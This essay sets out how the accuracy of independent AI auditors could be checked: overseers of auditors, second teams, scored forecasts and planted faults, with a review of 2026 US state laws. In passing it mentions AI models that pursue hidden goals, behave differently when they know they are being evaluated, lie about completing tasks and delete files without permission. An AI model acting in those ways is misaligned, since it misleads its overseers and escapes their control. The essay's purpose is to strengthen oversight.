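Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to set up an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The US Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron, had also earned millions of dollars consulting for it. The PCAOB writes auditing standards, inspects samples of auditors' work and can punish firms, so firms that audit badly are more likely to be caught and lose more when they are.

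Some foreign governments kept PCAOB inspectors out, which allowed researchers to compare auditors who faced inspection with auditors who didn't. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux reported that foreign auditors open to inspection found more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls and warned more often that a client might not survive. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. This is good evidence that inspection makes auditors stricter, but weaker evidence that it makes them more accurate, because some of the extra warnings could be false alarms.

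Inspections work poorly if auditors know which files the inspectors will open. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges that included altering past audit work after its staff obtained stolen information about planned PCAOB inspections. A body overseeing AI evaluators would need to keep secret which audits it plans to inspect, which is harder when there are only a few to choose from.

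A more basic problem is that inspectors can check whether an auditor followed a procedure more easily than whether the verdict was right. An accounting inspector can at least compare the auditor's work with invoices, bank records and established rules. An AI inspector would have fewer settled standards to apply, and would probably come from the same small profession as the auditor. In the Grenfell case, the service that accredited the certifiers relied too much on their candour, and an AI overseer could make the same mistake. An overseer is still worth having, but it should repeat some of the auditor's tests as well as read the reports.

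### Does rivalry correct experts?

The economist Roger Koppl would see a danger in giving one overseer sole control. *Public health and expert failure* (Koppl, 2021) defines an expert as anyone paid for an opinion and argues that monopoly makes bad advice more likely. Koppl assumes that experts have the same mixed motives as everyone else, that their understanding is limited, and that incentives affect even their honest errors. For example, an econometrician may search hard for mistakes when a result is unwelcome but not when it is welcome. The published results will then be biased even if the econometrician never meant to mislead anyone.

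A rival expert with different interests has a reason to look for mistakes that the first expert overlooked. Koppl thinks competition also makes experts explain themselves, because each must persuade the client that the others are wrong. He thinks failure is most likely when a monopoly expert decides for everyone else, and least likely when competing experts only advise. In *Expert Failure*, he also wants new experts to be free to enter the market.

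His main case is SAGE, the scientific group that advised the British government during the Covid pandemic. In the 2009 flu pandemic, SAGE had reviewed work from three independent groups of modellers, but by 2020 its declared role was to give "unified" advice. Koppl argues that too little variety among its members contributed to the neglect of lockdowns' economic costs. That is plausible, but SAGE had no rival whose advice he could compare with its own, and he acknowledges that many alleged failures are contested.

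*Epistemics for Forensics* (2008), which Koppl co-wrote, also provides some experimental support. It compared relying on one observer with asking several independent observers. Using several reduced by two-thirds the rate at which biased observers obscured the truth.

In New York State, by contrast, competition made car emissions tests more lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 private garages and other test centres. A garage that fails a car may lose a customer whose future repairs are worth thousands of dollars a year. Garages with more nearby competitors passed more cars, and each extra competitor increased leniency up to the sixth. New garages were more likely than established ones to respond to competition by being lenient. The effect was also larger for cars whose results were easier to manipulate, so differences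 between the cars are unlikely to explain it.

Koppl's theory allows for this problem, which he calls "narrow monopsony". It arises when an expert has many customers but only one who wants an opinion on a particular case. In the Duke University rape case, a private DNA laboratory withheld evidence that would have helped the accused, at the request of the district attorney, Michael Nifong. The laboratory could have found other work, but only Nifong controlled the DNA evidence in that case. A car owner who wants a pass, or a developer who wants a favourable safety report, has similar power.

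Suppose a model is dangerous and that each evaluator has an 80% chance of noticing. If the developer hires one evaluator, it has a 20% chance of a pass. If it can hire up to three independent evaluators in turn and publish only the first pass, the chance rises to

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

But if someone else chooses three evaluators and publishes every verdict, the chance that at least one raises an alarm is

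1 − 0.2³ ≈ 99%

The evaluators are equally skilled in both cases, and only the rules for choosing and publishing differ. The second rule also leads to more false alarms. If each evaluator wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, at least one of the three will flag a harmless model about 27% of the time. Someone then has to examine the disagreement, since stopping every release after a single alarm would block many safe models.

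Competition between evaluators should therefore help when the client can't choose the verdict. The evaluators need to judge the same version independently, and the client must not be able to drop one or hide its report. The evidence from New York is consistent with this, because garages whose customers were unlikely to leave were less likely to become lenient in response to competition.

### A second team

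To create this kind of rivalry, a second team could recheck a random fifth of all audits without telling the first team which ones. If a recheck cost as much as the original audit, this would add 20% to the total cost, or an average of $200,000 per $1 million audit.

Repeat testing can also reveal false alarms, because the second team can test a model the developer has withheld from release. In the earlier example of 200 models, a good second test might clear many of the 19 harmless models the first test flagged. The developer would have to keep the exact version the first team tested.

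A second team helps less if it shares the first team's blind spots. If each team finds 70% of faults and their misses are independent, together they miss only 9%. But suppose 20% of faults are invisible to the methods both teams use, and each team independently finds 87.5% of the rest. Each still finds 70% overall, but together they miss about 21%. A second team with different methods may therefore achieve more than a better team with the same methods.

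### Predictions that can fail

Evaluators' predictions would be more useful if they gave a probability, an event and a date, because a label such as "low risk" is hard to check. For example, an evaluator could predict a 20% chance that, within 90 days of release, the developer will confirm at least ten cases of the model deleting files without permission. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors record their questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results.

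The usual way to score such a prediction is the Brier score,

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the predicted probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The evaluator who said 20% scores 0.04 if nothing happens and 0.64 if it does. An evaluator who really believes the chance is *q* but reports *p* can expect an average score of

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

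The second term doesn't depend on what the evaluator reports, so the evaluator does best by reporting its honest belief, *p* = *q*. An evaluator who exaggerates in either direction should expect a worse score.

Writing predictions takes little effort, but somebody has to define the events precisely and decide afterwards whether they happened. Weather forecasters show that people can learn calibration from scored forecasts, and OpenAI's simulations of GPT-5.4 show that a developer can score forecasts of everyday misbehaviour. All evaluators should answer the same questions, because otherwise someone could earn a good score by predicting only easy events.

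Scoring predictions is nearly useless for rare disasters. Suppose each release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being followed by a catastrophe. An evaluator who always reports zero would average a Brier score only 0.000001 worse than one who reports the true chance, so it would take an enormous number of releases to tell the two evaluators apart. Scores work better for common events, and an evaluator who is good at predicting lying about tool use may not be good at predicting an epidemic.

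When a developer acts on a warning, the predicted event may never happen, which makes it hard to tell whether the warning was right. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by also predicting something still observable, such as what a second team will find when it tests the same version of the system.

### Planted faults

Evaluators can learn sooner how often they miss faults if someone gives them systems with known faults. Inspectors check garages in a similar way by sending in cars undercover. Bennett and colleagues cite a 2001 covert programme in Salt Lake City that found nearly 10% of garages openly tested one car in place of another.

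In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues planted a fault in an AI model by training it to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams to find the goal. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only question the model from outside, and failed. Four teams are too few to estimate how much access helps, but the result gives some support to the higher assurance levels.

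Suppose an overseer plants 20 faults and a team finds 14 of them. The detection rate, *d*, is 70%, but with only 20 faults, luck could account for much of that. A common formula for the 95% range, the Wilson interval, is

(*d* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*d*(1 − *d*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *n* is the number of planted faults and *z* is 1.96. Here the range is roughly 48% to 85%. The team might miss about half of such faults or only one in seven. Narrowing the range to about five points either side of 70% would take more than 300 planted faults.

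The result also gives an estimate of how many real faults remain. If the same team found 21 real faults, and they were as easy to find as the planted ones, there would be about 21 / 0.7 = 30 in total, leaving nine undiscovered. The ends of the range give totals of about 25 and 44.

But planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. People can only plant faults they have thought of, and evaluators have probably thought of many of the same ones. A planted fault may also be a single deliberate change, while a real one may come from several harmless-looking features working together. Suppose a team finds 90% of obvious faults and 20% of subtle ones. It will find about 69% of the planted faults if 14 of the 20 are obvious, but only 34% of the real ones if one in five is obvious.

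One partial remedy is to reuse real faults from past incidents. An overseer could give a team a version of a model from before its developer discovered a problem, provided the team hadn't already heard about the problem. This would at least test whether evaluators can find problems that nobody designed for a test.

Evaluators may also behave differently when they recognise a planted case, which is the human equivalent of evaluation awareness in AI models. Undark (2026) reports on a Houston forensic laboratory that slips mock cases into its firearms examiners' ordinary work. The examiners sometimes spotted the mock cases, and appeared to answer "inconclusive" more often when they did. Counting "inconclusive" as neither right nor wrong would make such examiners look more accurate than they are, so an overseer should report those answers separately.

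The exercise also needs systems with no planted fault. Otherwise, a team that flagged every system would find all 20 faults and earn a perfect score. If a team with a 70% detection rate also flagged six of 20 clean systems, the overseer would learn that its false-alarm rate was about 30%.

The most serious drawback may be that the faulty models are themselves dangerous. A model trained to deceive or attack must stay securely contained, and Anthropic has already had to deal with test material leaking into a later model's training. Evaluators may have to use weaker models for the most dangerous abilities, which makes the results less informative about the strongest models.

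### Incident reports and usage data

Planted faults measure what evaluators find in a test, while incident reports can show problems they missed that appeared in real use. These reports can improve later verdicts only if someone matches each incident with the earlier verdict on the same version of the model and sends the result to the evaluator.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about the AI hacking incidents of 2026 only because the companies involved chose to disclose them. The argument is strong in Anthropic's case, but Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its own systems before OpenAI traced it to a test.

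Compulsory reporting would help uncover the hidden cases, but raw counts can mislead. A company that reports ten incidents may have more dangerous models than one that reports two, or it may have five times as many users or search its records more carefully. Reports should therefore include how much people used the model and how the company looked for incidents. If regulators punish every report, companies will have less reason to search. Whistleblower protections provide another source of information when a company stays silent. For the highest assurance level, Brundage and colleagues also suggest paying rewards to people who expose hidden activity.

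With access to usage data, evaluators could check their predictions about common behaviour, as OpenAI did with its own forecasts. The main obstacle is users' privacy. To protect it, an evaluator could send a program to run on the developer's computers and receive only totals, such as the number of conversations in which a model lied about completing a task. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software for mutually protected evaluation, in which neither side sees the other's secrets, but only on small systems that weren't in live use. Developers would have to pay for the engineering, and evaluators would need to check that the records were complete.

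Incident reports and usage data are mostly a remedy for misses, since neither can show whether a blocked model would have caused harm.

### What the new laws require

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois is the first US state to require a yearly independent audit of large AI developers, and the third, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on them. The audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers", meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Freeman Mathis & Gary, *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), but the audits aren't due to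 begin until 1 January 2028.

The auditors will check whether a developer follows its own safety protocols. The law firm Akerman compares this to securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves others to judge it. A company that keeps weak promises could therefore pass an honest audit, while one that promises more runs a greater risk of failing. Management-system certificates have a similar problem.

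SB 315 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes confidential channels and protections for employees who raise concerns. A state agency will run the reporting system and prepare annual reports. The agency could compare incidents with earlier audits, which would be a useful start on feedback, but LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no duty to do so and no test of the auditors' accuracy. Outside researchers may not be able to make the comparison because the law exempts some of the information from public disclosure requests.

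California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law. CIO Dive's account doesn't mention any measurement of the verifiers' error rates. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date unregistered auditors can't sell the audits the law covers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can investigate auditors and remove those who break the rules.

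Those rules concern independence and honesty. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. An earlier version also barred them from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but that ban no longer appears in the official summary of the law, so an auditor could apparently apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends. The register will help expose dishonest auditors, but an honest one who misses half of all faults could stay on it indefinitely. The state agency can adopt further regulations to carry out the law, and might be able to use that power to collect predictions and outcomes.

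The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker because it is voluntary and has no legal force. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Press accounts describe no test of whether the auditors' conclusions are right.

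The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would have verifiers address a better question than the Illinois law does. According to Freedman and Hadfield, who support the bill, licensed verifiers would judge whether a company's safety framework actually keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. They also hope the bill will create a market for verification. Whether that market would reward accuracy depends on who chooses the verifier. If developers choose, the problem seen with the New York garages could recur, and licensing would reduce that risk only if the licensing body checked verdicts and withdrew licences from inaccurate verifiers.

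According to these accounts, neither the enacted laws nor the Accord require anyone to measure how often auditors are right. They deal mainly with whether an audit happens and whether the auditor is independent. Illinois comes closest to providing feedback, through its incident reports.

| Reform | Fault it addresses | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Dependence on the developer's money | Dependence on the fund, lack of feedback |
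| Random assignment | Developers choosing lenient evaluators | Poor tests, lack of feedback |
| Cooling-off periods | Hope of a job with the developer | Other ties within a small profession |
| Overseer of auditors | Careless or dishonest audits | Mistakes that the overseer shares |
| Higher assurance levels | Too little access, hidden systems | Unknown error rates |
| Second team with published results | Individual misses and false alarms | Blind spots that both teams share |
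| Scored predictions | Vague verdicts, overconfidence | Rare disasters, harm from withheld models |
| Planted faults and clean systems | Unknown rates of misses and false alarms in tests | Faults that nobody thought to plant |
| Incident reporting | Harm that developers keep hidden | False alarms, harm that nobody detects |
| Access to usage data | Unknown rates of everyday misbehaviour | Harm outside the developer's systems |
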